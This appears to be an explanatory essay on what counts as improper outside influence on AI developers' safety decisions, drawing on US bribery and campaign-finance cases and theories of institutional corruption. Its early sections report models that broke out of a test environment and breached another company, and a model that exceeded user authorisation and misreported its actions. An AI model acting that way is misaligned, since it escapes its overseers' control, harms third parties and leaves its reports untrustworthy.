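# Defining improper influence by investors, customers and lobbies over AI developers' safety decisions

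## What is a safety decision, and who outside the company can influence it?

AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety decision is a developer's choice about training, testing, safeguards, use restrictions, delay or release that changes how much danger a model poses to people who never bought it. Choices that affect only the company itself are not safety decisions.

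Outside parties (investors, customers, lobbies and campaign groups that belong to neither the management nor the staff) often want a safety decision to go a particular way, and they have means of pressing for it. Much of this pressure is ordinary commerce or argument. The rest is improper influence, which includes influence that nobody should have exerted on the decision-maker and influence that the decision-maker should not have given in to. It is hard to say where improper influence begins, partly because lawyers and political theorists developed many of the existing tests with public officials in mind.

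The people who make these decisions think the decisions matter a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and of the societies that govern it. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how it tested them. The developer's willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong also affects whether people lose control of it.

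### What developers decide

The earliest choice is whether and when to start training a model. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining (the initial training stage) of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers can also stop partway. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after two models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. On August 28 it restarted its large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI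 training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier, which would make the middle of training a regular decision point.

Developers also decide what to test, usually in a safety framework, a published policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires every covered model to go through a suite of tests before release. The results go to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for a slower "deep dive" and also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. These choices attract little attention. Yet someone who wanted a model released by a certain date would not have to dispute a bad result if the test that might produce it were never run.

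A release threshold is a level of danger at which the developer promises to act before going further. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, such as by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it poses a qualitatively new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development. Some risk remains after any safeguard, and OpenAI undertakes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. The company again largely decides for itself what level is acceptable.

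Developers can also change the thresholds, which affects every later model. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outran its safety research. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

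Paying customers notice safety decisions most when they involve safeguards or use restrictions. A safeguard makes dangerous use harder, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests or by monitoring how people use it. A use restriction is a rule about who may use a model and for what. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced tougher safeguards for a model called Astra, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, conceded that the measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Customers whose legitimate work is stopped have a real grievance, whether or not the safeguard is justified.

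### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

The last choice is whether to release a finished model or wait. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had intended to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle complex tasks with less human help.

In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking back, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two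 safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from being lazy, which means giving up when a task hits friction. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope. Customers would presumably pay for such a product largely because it is persistent, and the fault was closely related to that persistence. Jain's statement gave neither the pass mark nor the model's score. If OpenAI had quietly lowered the mark and released the model, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

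Accounts differ on how final the decision was. Free Press Journal wrote that OpenAI had abandoned the release. Beaumont's Associated Press article, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay and traced it to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced. "Delay" better fits OpenAI's later account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which gives GPT-6.1 Astra as the example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its standards. The timing was commercially awkward either way, since the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

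For releases under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the details may have changed, but in November the company still named the same group and committee. Someone looking to influence a release could therefore try the staff who run the tests, the advisers who read the results, the executive who decides, or the directors who can overrule the executive.

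### What outside parties can do

An investor puts in money and usually gets a share of the company, which may come with votes and sometimes a right to name a director. How much the votes matter varies. Anthropic's founders, for example, hold a special share that will let them largely run the company, on Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Investors can also have influence without votes, through staged funding. The investor commits to a total but pays in instalments, some of them due only if the company meets a condition, such as reaching a revenue figure or launching a product. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more on certain conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

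Shareholders in a listed company can also sell their shares, and managers watch the share price. The price does not always fall when a company chooses caution. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, though a one-day price change has many causes.

Customers can influence a developer's safety decisions through what they buy and by threatening to buy elsewhere. The strength of that threat depends mostly on how much of the developer's revenue the customer provides. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more with Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. At that pace, a customer spending $10 million a year accounts for roughly 0.03% of sales. Losing it would make little difference to Anthropic, but losing a customer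 that provided a tenth of revenue would matter. Customers can also encourage responsible practices. Amodei wrote that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, rivals tend to take an interest in it, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

A lobby is an organised group, such as a trade association, that tries to change decisions on behalf of an interest or a cause. It typically has neither shares to vote nor large orders to cancel, so it tries to influence the people around the developer. It can campaign to turn customers, recruits or voters against a decision. It can spend money on elections and on lobbying legislators, hoping for laws that require or forbid what the developer would otherwise decide for itself. It can also persuade by publishing research or briefing executives. Individuals with a large audience also try to persuade, on both sides of the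 debate over AI's dangers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, told CBS News that warnings of extinction were "doomsday narratives".

Outside parties in this sense include a government department acting as a customer for AI services, but not a regulator issuing a lawful order.

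The roles overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own cloud customers and compete with it. Sales through the three made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $269 billion with them over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic acknowledged that such reliance could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power (Reuters, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026).

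Suppose a manager at a cloud company of this kind asks a developer to relax a safeguard. The company might be acting as a reseller whose clients are complaining, a shareholder with billions still to invest, the owner of the machines that run the developer's models, or a competitor that would not mind seeing the developer do badly. The manager need not say which, and may not know. The manager also doesn't need to threaten anything, because both sides already know what the cloud company could withhold.

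### Whom the decision-maker works for

Whether someone should have resisted a request depends on whose interests they were supposed to serve. In law, the principal is the person or body on whose behalf a decision-maker must act. A head of testing is an employee, so their principal is the company.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else. Directors owe one to the corporation and its stockholders, but not to customers or lobbies or, in an ordinary corporation, to strangers a model might harm. An investor is therefore both an outside party and one of the people for whose benefit the directors must act. But directors owe this duty to the stockholders as a group, so one stockholder with a private aim, such as protecting its own rival product, cannot claim the directors' loyalty for that aim.

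A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the duty, not people harmed by a model. Directors can therefore cite the statute to justify delaying a release at the stockholders' expense, but they can often also claim to have balanced these interests when they release early.

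### Three questions and five cases

Any definition of improper influence has to address three questions: which decision the influence affected, what duty the decision-maker had, and what means the outside party used. Someone who says "the investors forced the release" may mean that the release was too dangerous to bargain over, that the chief executive owed loyalty to someone else, or that the investors made a threat they had no business making. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, since honest advice can lead to a dangerous release and a bribe can buy a decision that was correct anyway.

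Five invented cases will help test definitions. In each, the developer has a published safety framework, and nobody yet knows for certain how dangerous the model is.

1. An investor secretly pays the head of testing $500,000 to pass a model. The person under influence is an employee, and the decision is a test result that others will rely on.
2. An investor makes a $2 billion instalment conditional on the release of a model by a set date. The condition is in the funding contract, and the board has read it.
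3. A customer worth 10% of revenue tells the chief executive that it will leave unless the developer removes a safeguard. The customer says the safeguard gets in the way of its work.
4. A trade group threatens an advertising campaign against the developer unless it weakens a published release threshold. The change would apply to later models as well as the current one.
5. A donor offers the developer money to delay a release by six months. The donor wants no shares and no product, and is the only outside party of the five pressing for more caution.

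## Must there be an explicit exchange for influence on an official to be corrupt?

Nearly everyone would call the first case, in which an investor secretly pays the head of testing $500,000, corrupt. The obvious explanation is that the investor bought a decision. Over the past fifty years the US Supreme Court has moved towards treating a quid pro quo, in which someone gives a benefit in return for a particular decision, as the core of official corruption. In campaign finance it now treats this as the only kind of corruption. A head of testing isn't a public official, and a separate body of law, commercial bribery, covers payments to companies' employees. But judges have argued for decades, in real cases, about whether influence can be corrupt without a bargain, and those cases have mostly involved officials.

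### The elements of a bribe

The federal statute on bribing federal officials, section 201(b) of the criminal code, has four main elements. The official must seek, accept or agree to accept a thing of value, and must do so "corruptly". There must be an official act, which means roughly a governmental decision. The official must also take the benefit in return for being influenced in that act. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

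The thing of value can be almost anything, and it can go to another person or entity instead of the official. The quid pro quo links it to an official act. In 1999 the Supreme Court defined a quid pro quo as a specific intent to give or receive something of value in exchange for an official act, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson repeated that definition in her dissent in *Snyder v. United States* (2024).

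A payment to an official can be a crime even without an exchange. Section 201(c) prohibits taking a gratuity, which is a payment "for or because of" an official act, and prosecutors don't have to prove a bargain or a corrupt state of mind. Congress treats this as a less serious crime than bribery, with a maximum sentence of two years. The majority in *Snyder* explained that a bribe can corrupt the decision itself, while a gratuity comes after it.

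### How plainly must the two sides agree?

Robert McCormick was a West Virginia legislator who supported letting foreign-trained doctors practise on temporary permits while they studied for the state's licensing exams. Some of the doctors repeatedly failed those exams. During his 1984 re-election campaign, McCormick told the doctors' lobbyist that the campaign was expensive and that he had not heard from the doctors. He soon received $900 in cash, followed by three more cash payments. He reported none of the payments as campaign contributions or as income. The next spring he sponsored a bill to license experienced doctors permanently without the exams, and two weeks after it passed, the doctors paid him again.

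A jury convicted McCormick of extortion "under color of official right", an offence under the Hobbs Act that overlaps heavily with taking a bribe. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The majority reasoned that legislators support bills that help their constituents every day and candidates have to raise money from somebody, so donations and helpful votes will often fall close together. If the timing were enough, prosecutors could charge almost anyone in politics. The Court held that, unless the official uses force or fear, a campaign contribution becomes extortion only when the official takes it in return for an explicit promise to perform, or not to perform, an official act. It sent the case back because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding such a promise, but it did not find McCormick innocent. It also left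 open whether the rule covers other benefits, such as meals and travel.

A year later, *Evans v. United States* (1992) showed that the explicit promise is easier to establish than it sounds. An FBI agent posing as a property developer asked Evans, a Georgia county commissioner, for help in rezoning 25 acres, and gave him $7,000 in cash and a $1,000 cheque for his campaign. Evans argued that the jury could have convicted him for passively accepting a contribution. The Supreme Court held that an official commits extortion if he obtains a payment he isn't entitled to, knowing that the payer made it in return for official acts, even if he never demanded it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, concurring, added that the two sides need not state the bargain expressly, because otherwise "knowing winks and nods" would defeat the law. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, said the majority had "simply made up"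 the exchange requirement, which he could not find in the common law of extortion or in the statute.

The FBI's recordings illustrate such a bargain. Evans said that he and the agent were both "groping" for what they needed to say to each other. He also said he would do the same work whether the agent gave him $1,000, $3,000 or $6,000, because he had promised to help.

One way to reconcile the two cases is to read "explicit" as meaning definite, whether or not anyone put the understanding into words. A jury can then infer the bargain from what people did. Kennedy's opinion supports that reading, though he wrote only for himself on this point.

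### What must the official do in return?

While Bob McDonnell was governor of Virginia, he and his wife took $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from Jonnie Williams, the chief executive of Star Scientific. According to Justia's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), Williams wanted the governor's help in getting public universities to study Anatabloc, the company's nutritional supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings and hosted an event, and a jury convicted him.

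The Court unanimously threw out the conviction in 2016. SCOTUSblog's *McDonnell v. United States* sets out the test. There must be a specific and focused question or matter that involves a formal exercise of governmental power, such as whether a state university should run a particular study. The official must make a decision or take an action on it, or agree to do so. Setting up a meeting, making a call or hosting an event doesn't count by itself, but pressing or advising another official to make such a decision can.

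The bribery statutes, then, don't stop an official from selling access. Murphy (2017), then a law student at Duke, thought the Court had drawn a reasonable line but warned that it may protect some "seemingly nefarious conduct". People often get the decision they want through a private meeting with the governor, and rivals who didn't pay don't have that opportunity.

### Rewards after the decision

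James Snyder was the mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought five rubbish trucks from a local dealership for about $1.1 million, under two contracts. The friend he had put in charge of bidding testified to writing specifications that favoured the dealership. Shortly after the second contract, Snyder visited the owners, told them he needed money and asked for $15,000. They gave him $13,000. He told investigators that the money was for consulting, but employees testified that he had never done any.

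Prosecutors in *Snyder* used section 666, which applies to state and local officials who corruptly accept anything of value "intending to be influenced or rewarded". The Court held by six votes to three that the section covers bribes and leaves gratuities to other laws. A payment is a bribe if the official agrees to it before acting, even if the money arrives later. For example, a mayor who accepts a promise of $13,000 before awarding a contract has taken a bribe, even if he collects the money a year later. If he first asks for money after awarding the contract, the payment is a gratuity.

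Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the statute's wording, history and reach. He argued that a broad reading would leave some 19 million state and local officials guessing which gifts could send them to prison. The government couldn't tell the Court where the line was, or whether a $100 doughnut-shop gift card for a refuse collector would be a crime. Jackson replied that "rewarded" plainly covers rewards, that "corruptly" already protects people who don't know they are doing wrong, and that the gratuities prosecutors had charged looked nothing like gift cards. She also pointed out that the trial court had found enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to conclude that there was an agreement in advance.

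The majority's distinction makes some sense for people who deal with each other only once, since a surprise gift can't have influenced a decision already made. It works less well for people who expect to deal with each other again. After a dealership rewards one mayor, the next mayor can expect the same without anyone mentioning money before the next contract.

### The same dispute in campaign finance

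Bribery law punishes an exchange after it has happened, while campaign-finance law tries to make exchanges less likely by limiting what people can give. The modern limits grew partly out of a deal over milk price supports. According to the Senate Watergate Committee, President Nixon told his aides to have dairy industry leaders reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign as a condition for announcing an increase. The dairymen agreed, and the announcement followed. In 1974 Congress capped individual donations to a candidate at $1,000 per election, a limit that has since risen to $3,500.

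In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Court upheld the cap on contributions but struck down limits on what people spend independently of a candidate. It accepted the cap because of the danger, and the appearance, of quid pro quo corruption. The cap applies to every donor, including people who want nothing in return, so from the start the Court let Congress guard against corrupt exchanges with a rule that also covers other contributions.

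The Supreme Court took longer to settle what else might count as corruption. In *Colorado Republican II* (2001), it upheld limits on how much a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. The Court described corruption as including "undue influence on an officeholder's judgment", which in campaign finance means influence over an official short of an exchange. By contrast, *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend independently on elections, declared that ingratiation and access are not corruption. In *McCutcheon* (2014), the Court struck down the cap on one donor's total giving to federal candidates and party committees ($123,200 for the 2013–14 election cycle). The controlling opinion held that Congress may target only quid pro quo corruption, or "dollars for political favors".

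In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, decided 6–3 on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Colorado Republican II* and removed the limits on coordinated party spending. Kavanaugh, again writing for the majority, said that the Court had already "squarely rejected" undue influence as a reason to restrict campaign money. Gratitude, access and general influence can't justify a limit either. The remaining concern was that donors would circumvent the limits on giving to candidates. A donor who may give a candidate only $7,000 across the primary and general elections might give a party far more and have the party spend it on that candidate.

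Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but rejected it. The party decides how to use the money, so a donor who expects or hopes that it will reach a particular candidate has no quid pro quo. If the donor directs the money to a candidate, an "earmarking" rule already counts it towards the $7,000 cap. Parties must also disclose what they receive and spend, so investigators can look into large gifts. Most states let parties coordinate spending freely, and no evidence of corruption by this route had emerged in those states. He concluded that, with the contribution caps, the earmarking rule and disclosure already in place, a further limit restricted more speech than its small benefit could justify.

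Justice Elena Kagan's dissent did not try to rescue undue influence. She said that *Colorado Republican II* had mentioned it only in a parenthesis, and that its result rested on the risk of quid pro quo deals. Her objection was that such deals had just become much easier to make, and she worked through the arithmetic. A presidential candidate, whom she called John Smith, sets up a joint fund with the national party and its 50 state parties. One donor can write the fund a single cheque covering the legal maximum for each:

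$$\$7{,}000 + \$44{,}300 + (50 \times \$10{,}000) = \$551{,}300$$

The state parties typically pass their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day. The national party can then use the money to pay Smith's bills, including rent and catering. The donor has in effect given Smith nearly 80 times the limit.

Suppose Smith tells the donor that a gift to the fund will bring a subsidy for the donor's latest venture, and the donor sends a cheque without saying where the money should go. Kagan wrote that this is a quid pro quo without an earmark. Disclosure of the cheque would not reveal the promise. Kavanaugh answered that *McCutcheon* had rejected a similar argument, because any agreement to direct the money to a candidate would trigger the earmarking rule. He also noted that the bribery laws already forbid exchanging contributions for official acts. Kagan replied that the scheme in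 *McCutcheon* had depended on illegal earmarking and that her example did not.

Kagan's example is hard to answer on the mechanics. The evidence from the states has some value, but it shows only what investigators have found, and a private promise followed by a lawful cheque is difficult to detect. Lawyers at Skadden (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026, *NRSC v. FEC*) expect candidates to use joint funds more and advise organisations to check that their own policies cover these funds. They also note that the ruling leaves in place the restrictions on coordination by outside groups.

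None of the nine justices defended the broad definition of corruption in 2026. They disagreed about how much conduct a preventive rule has to cover when the wrong it is meant to prevent is narrowly defined and well hidden. A company faces the same question when it writes rules for its own staff.

### Which of the arguments bind a company?

Much of the case for a narrow test is about fair warning. A person who faces ten years in prison should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden, and people generally know when they are trading a decision for money. But a rule can give fair warning without being narrow, as long as it is clear. Kavanaugh conceded in *Snyder* that a ban on every gratuity "might be clear enough", though he thought it absurd as criminal law. It is much less absurd as a condition of employment, where the penalty might be returning the gift, stepping aside from a decision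 or, at worst, losing the job. The federal government already restricts gifts to its employees this way. Its ethics rules let officials accept gifts worth $20 or less on one occasion, among other exceptions. After the McDonnell ruling, the National Law Review pointed to a separate federal provision that bars employees from taking anything from people whose interests their duties could affect. That provision doesn't require proof of an exchange, and an AI developer could apply the same rule to everyone who tests or approves its models.

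The justices also distrust prosecutors. In *Snyder* the majority repeated that courts cannot read a criminal statute on the assumption that the government will use it responsibly. The worry is smaller for companies, which don't imprison people, but it still applies. An executive tired of a cautious tester could use a vague rule against "outside influence" to punish them for a conference dinner. This is a good reason to make the rule precise and have someone other than that executive enforce it, but not to limit the rule to bribes.

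In the campaign-finance cases, the Court relied mainly on free speech and said that doubtful cases should be decided in its favour. The First Amendment restrains government, so a developer that forbids its directors to accept an investor's hospitality does not abridge anyone's speech in the constitutional sense. The free-speech argument would apply if a legislature wrote the rule, particularly one that stopped a trade group from running advertisements against a developer.

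The argument from ordinary politics is harder to set aside, because it doesn't depend on prison or the Constitution. Elected officials are supposed to respond to their supporters, who are often grateful and want to meet them. Companies also have to listen to investors and customers, and a rule that made every friendly meeting suspect would be unworkable. How well the comparison holds depends on whether an investor has the same kind of claim on a safety decision that a constituent has on a vote, which courts did not need to consider in the cases about officials.

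The objections to the narrow test apply more easily to companies. Two people who understand each other can make a deal without stating it, and people who know the rule can arrange their dealings to stay outside it, as Kagan's donor does. Investors, customers and lobbies have better opportunities than most to do this, since they meet a developer's executives repeatedly and have many lawful ways to provide a benefit, such as a larger order or another round of investment. Dennis Thompson and Lawrence Lessig, two theorists of institutional corruption, argue that influence can corrupt even without an unspoken deal.

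Defenders of the narrow test can still fairly ask what separates improper influence from successful persuasion if no exchange is required. Kavanaugh, quoting *McCutcheon*, accepted that the line between a quid pro quo and general influence "may seem vague at times". But "undue influence", in the campaign-finance sense, has no measure of how much is too much, so staff at a developer that simply banned it would have to guess what the ban covered.

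### The secret payment and the conditional instalment

The secret payment has every element of a bribe except a public official. The $500,000 is a thing of value, the investor gives it in return for a pass, and the pass is a specific decision on a specific model. The head of testing may only advise the people who approve a release, but under *McDonnell* such advice counts as an official act when a public official gives it. The secrecy suggests that both sides know they are doing wrong. It doesn't matter that the model might have passed anyway. Section 666 also covers agents of private organisations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal assistance, so it could apply directly if the developer were one of them.

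Small changes to the facts alter the answer. If the investor says nothing beforehand and sends the $500,000 a month after the model passes, the payment is a gratuity under the reasoning in *Snyder*. If the investor pays the head of testing only for a private meeting, and uses it to complain about how slow the tests are, the investor has bought access under the reasoning in *McDonnell*. A sensible developer would object to all three payments for much the same reason, which is that other people rely on the tester's judgement and the tester now has a personal reason to please the investor.

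The conditional instalment raises the opposite difficulty, because the exchange is explicit but few people would call staged funding bribery. The contract names the sum ($2 billion), the decision (release) and the date, which makes it more explicit than the bargain in any of these cases. If an explicit exchange were enough to make influence corrupt, the instalment would be a plainer example of corruption than the secret payment, whose parties could at least deny the bargain.

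The instalment seems to lack the "corruptly" element. On the account in *Snyder*, a bribe is wrong because the official acts for private gain and not for the public good. Here the money goes to the company, which is the directors' principal, and the board has read the terms. That doesn't settle whether the payment is corrupt, because the federal statute also covers benefits paid to someone other than the official, and a chief executive with a large shareholding may also gain a good deal from the $2 billion. But nobody disputes that there was an exchange, so the difficulty is whether the board was entitled to agree to a release date in return for the money.

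Now suppose the investor's lawyers delete the condition. The company will receive the $2 billion whatever it does, but the investor mentions over dinner that it hopes the model will be released by spring, with another funding round due in the summer. This creates an expectation but not a promise, so it doesn't count as corrupt under the exchange test. The board may feel almost as much pressure as before, and it no longer has a written term that it could debate, disclose or refuse.

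## What do broader theories of corruption count as improper?

Several political theorists and philosophers argue that influence can be corrupt even when neither side promises anything, as when an investor tells a company's board over dinner that he hopes for a spring release. They wrote mostly about legislators and public officials, though many expected the idea to apply to companies too. They disagree about what someone has to show before calling an influence corrupt, and about whether anyone has to be at fault.

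### Thompson: money the institution needs

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, built his theory on the case of the Keating Five. The philosopher Seumas Miller recounts it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption*. Charles Keating, a property developer, gave generously to the campaigns of five US senators, then asked for help in stopping a regulator from seizing the assets of a business he controlled. The regulator got a new chair, but two years later the authorities seized the assets anyway and sued Keating for fraud and racketeering. At least some of the senators did not seem to have a bribe-taker's motives. Senators are supposed to raise campaign money and do favours for constituents, yet Thompson thought conduct like this could damage democracy as much as bribery does.

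In *Ethics in Congress* (1995) he gave three conditions for this kind of corruption, which City Ethics' *Ethics in Congress I* quotes:

- The legislator's gain is political rather than personal, as with a campaign donation.
- The service the legislator provides is "procedurally improper". The person who gets the help may deserve it, but a legislator shouldn't be giving it in that way.
- The connection between the gain and the service tends to damage the legislature or the democratic process.

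City Ethics applies the conditions to a council member who intervenes in a zoning case. The member's gain is political, and the council has no role in zoning decisions. If the public knew, it might well conclude that people with money can get a council member to interfere. The member doesn't have to threaten the zoning board openly, because the board knows the council can cut its budget.

Thompson asks whether the conditions under which officials accept money and provide services tend to subvert the proper procedure, so nobody has to prove what the legislator was thinking. In a bribery case, by contrast, the motive of the official or the payer links the money to the favour. Conflict-of-interest rules similarly require officials to stay out of situations that have led to corruption before, however good their intentions.

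Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, revised the conditions to describe what the official provides as access more than action. He notes that studies have generally found no significant correlation between donations and votes in Congress, but have found that big donors get more access. Access can be fair in itself, but it becomes corrupt when its connection with the gain tends to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures. These are matters of degree, so a case can be partly institutional corruption and partly ordinary individual corruption.

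The dinner partly meets the revised conditions. The company would get money it needs from the next funding round, and the investor gets a private hearing on the release date that the people who would bear the risk do not get. A critic would still have to show that such hearings tend to subvert the developer's own procedures, for example because testers keep getting less time than the safety framework calls for when a funding round is close. A critic might be able to show this from the records of a dozen releases, but not from one dinner.

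Thompson's theory also affects the choice of remedy. A developer can forbid its head of testing to take $500,000, because the company doesn't need the payment, but it can't give up raising capital. Where an institution needs the gain, Thompson says, reformers have to find a better way to supply it. Drug research needs funding, for instance, but the money doesn't have to come directly from drug companies.

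Thompson holds that individuals can have a responsibility to try to end the corruption, or at least to limit the harm, even if none of them had a corrupt motive.

### Lessig: influence and dependence

In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig defines institutional corruption as a "systemic and strategic influence" that is legal, or even ethical by current standards, but diverts an institution from its purpose or makes that purpose harder to achieve. He compares it to a magnet pulling a compass needle away from north. If an institution needs public trust to do its work, an influence that weakens that trust also counts.

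Lessig uses "systemic" to mean regular and predictable, and "strategic" to mean that other people use the influence to bring about the deviation. Laziness makes institutions less effective, but it isn't corruption under this definition because nobody is using it for anything. Money is the most common corrupting influence, though Lessig thinks ideology could corrupt a court without any payment.

Someone applying this definition has to identify the institution's purpose, the influence and the deviation, but doesn't have to find a guilty person. The finding also doesn't settle whether anyone should stop the influence. Lessig says that the *Washington Post* "corrupted" Richard Nixon's presidency, since its reporting made the administration less effective and less trusted, and that it was right to do so. He would also say that someone could corrupt the Mafia. So a critic who showed that investors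 had corrupted an AI developer in Lessig's sense would still have to argue that the influence was improper.

Lessig's narrower idea, dependence corruption, comes closer to settling what is improper. An institution is corrupt in this sense if it depends on people other than those it is supposed to depend on. He reads the US Constitution as requiring Congress to depend on the people alone, but candidates first need money from a small group of funders, who in effect hold their own election before the public votes. A critic has to show whom the institution should depend on and whom it does depend on, but doesn't have to trace any particular decision to the money. Thompson grants that this is simpler than his own test but objects that it barely applies to a lobbyist who travels and socialises with politicians without giving them anything they depend on.

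Lessig calls many of the people involved "good souls". In his view, members of Congress do nothing wrong by raising money within the system, but they are wrong not to try to change it. Miller replies that legislators can have a duty to change the system only if they know about it and their part in it. If they know this, they also share responsibility for the money they raise. This seems right, although a legislator who is the only one to give up fundraising will probably lose the next election and leave the system unchanged.

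### Miller: damage that somebody could have avoided

Miller's own theory has a stricter fault requirement. He holds that institutions exist to provide some human good, as universities provide knowledge. An act is institutional corruption only if it undermines the institution's process or purpose or damages the character of someone in an institutional role, or if it is the kind of act that tends to do so. Someone must also be responsible. This can be the person who acted, if they used the opportunities of a role in the institution and intended the damage, foresaw it or should have foreseen it. It can also be the person whose character was damaged, if they could have avoided the damage.

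Miller calls damage that nobody could have avoided "corrosion". He imagines a court system whose funding shrinks over decades. The magistrates' training and judgments slowly get worse, but nobody notices and nobody could prevent it. If the magistrates found out, could get more money and chose to do nothing, the corrosion might become corruption. A developer's testing could decline in the same way if testers got slightly less time for each new model and nobody kept count. If the chief executive then saw the figures and chose to carry on as before, that might also become corruption.

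The theory is useful for companies because it covers institutional roles, such as chief executive, as well as public offices, and because good motives are no defence under it. Miller counts it as corruption when police officers fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice. By the same reasoning, a tester who exaggerated a model's dangers to delay a release would corrupt the test, even if the delay turned out to be wise.

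### Ceva and Ferretti: using power for something you can't account for

In their *Introduction* (2023) to a symposium on their book *Political Corruption*, the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti locate the wrong of corruption in how officials use their power. On their account, a public office comes with a mandate, meaning the terms on which its holder has power. An official acts corruptly by using that power to pursue an agenda whose rationale doesn't fit the mandate.

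Ceva and Ferretti discuss a teacher who gives high marks to students in return for sexual favours. Marking is part of the job, but they hold that the corruption wrongs the teacher's colleagues, to whom the teacher couldn't justify marking in this way. Miller objects that the main wrong is surely to the students. His objection matters for AI developers because the people a dangerous model might hurt are in much the same position as the students. They don't work for the developer, so its staff don't owe them the explanations that colleagues owe each other.

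A critic using this account has to show what the official's agenda was and that it didn't fit the mandate, but doesn't have to show any harm. According to the University of Geneva's summary of the book, corruption is wrong even when its bad consequences are unclear or debatable. This helps in judging safety decisions, because it may be years before anyone knows how dangerous a model was. Fault lies with the officials who misuse their power, but their colleagues have duties as well. Ceva and Ferretti argue in their reply to critics, *The Open Texture of Public Institutional Action and Its Corruption*, that every officeholder must act accountably and call on the others to do the same.

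The theory covers public institutions and private bodies with a public mandate, such as a company that runs a prison. An AI developer that trains models for its own business has no such mandate. To apply the theory to that developer, one would have to treat its charter or safety framework as the source of the mandate.

### Is this a complaint about inequality?

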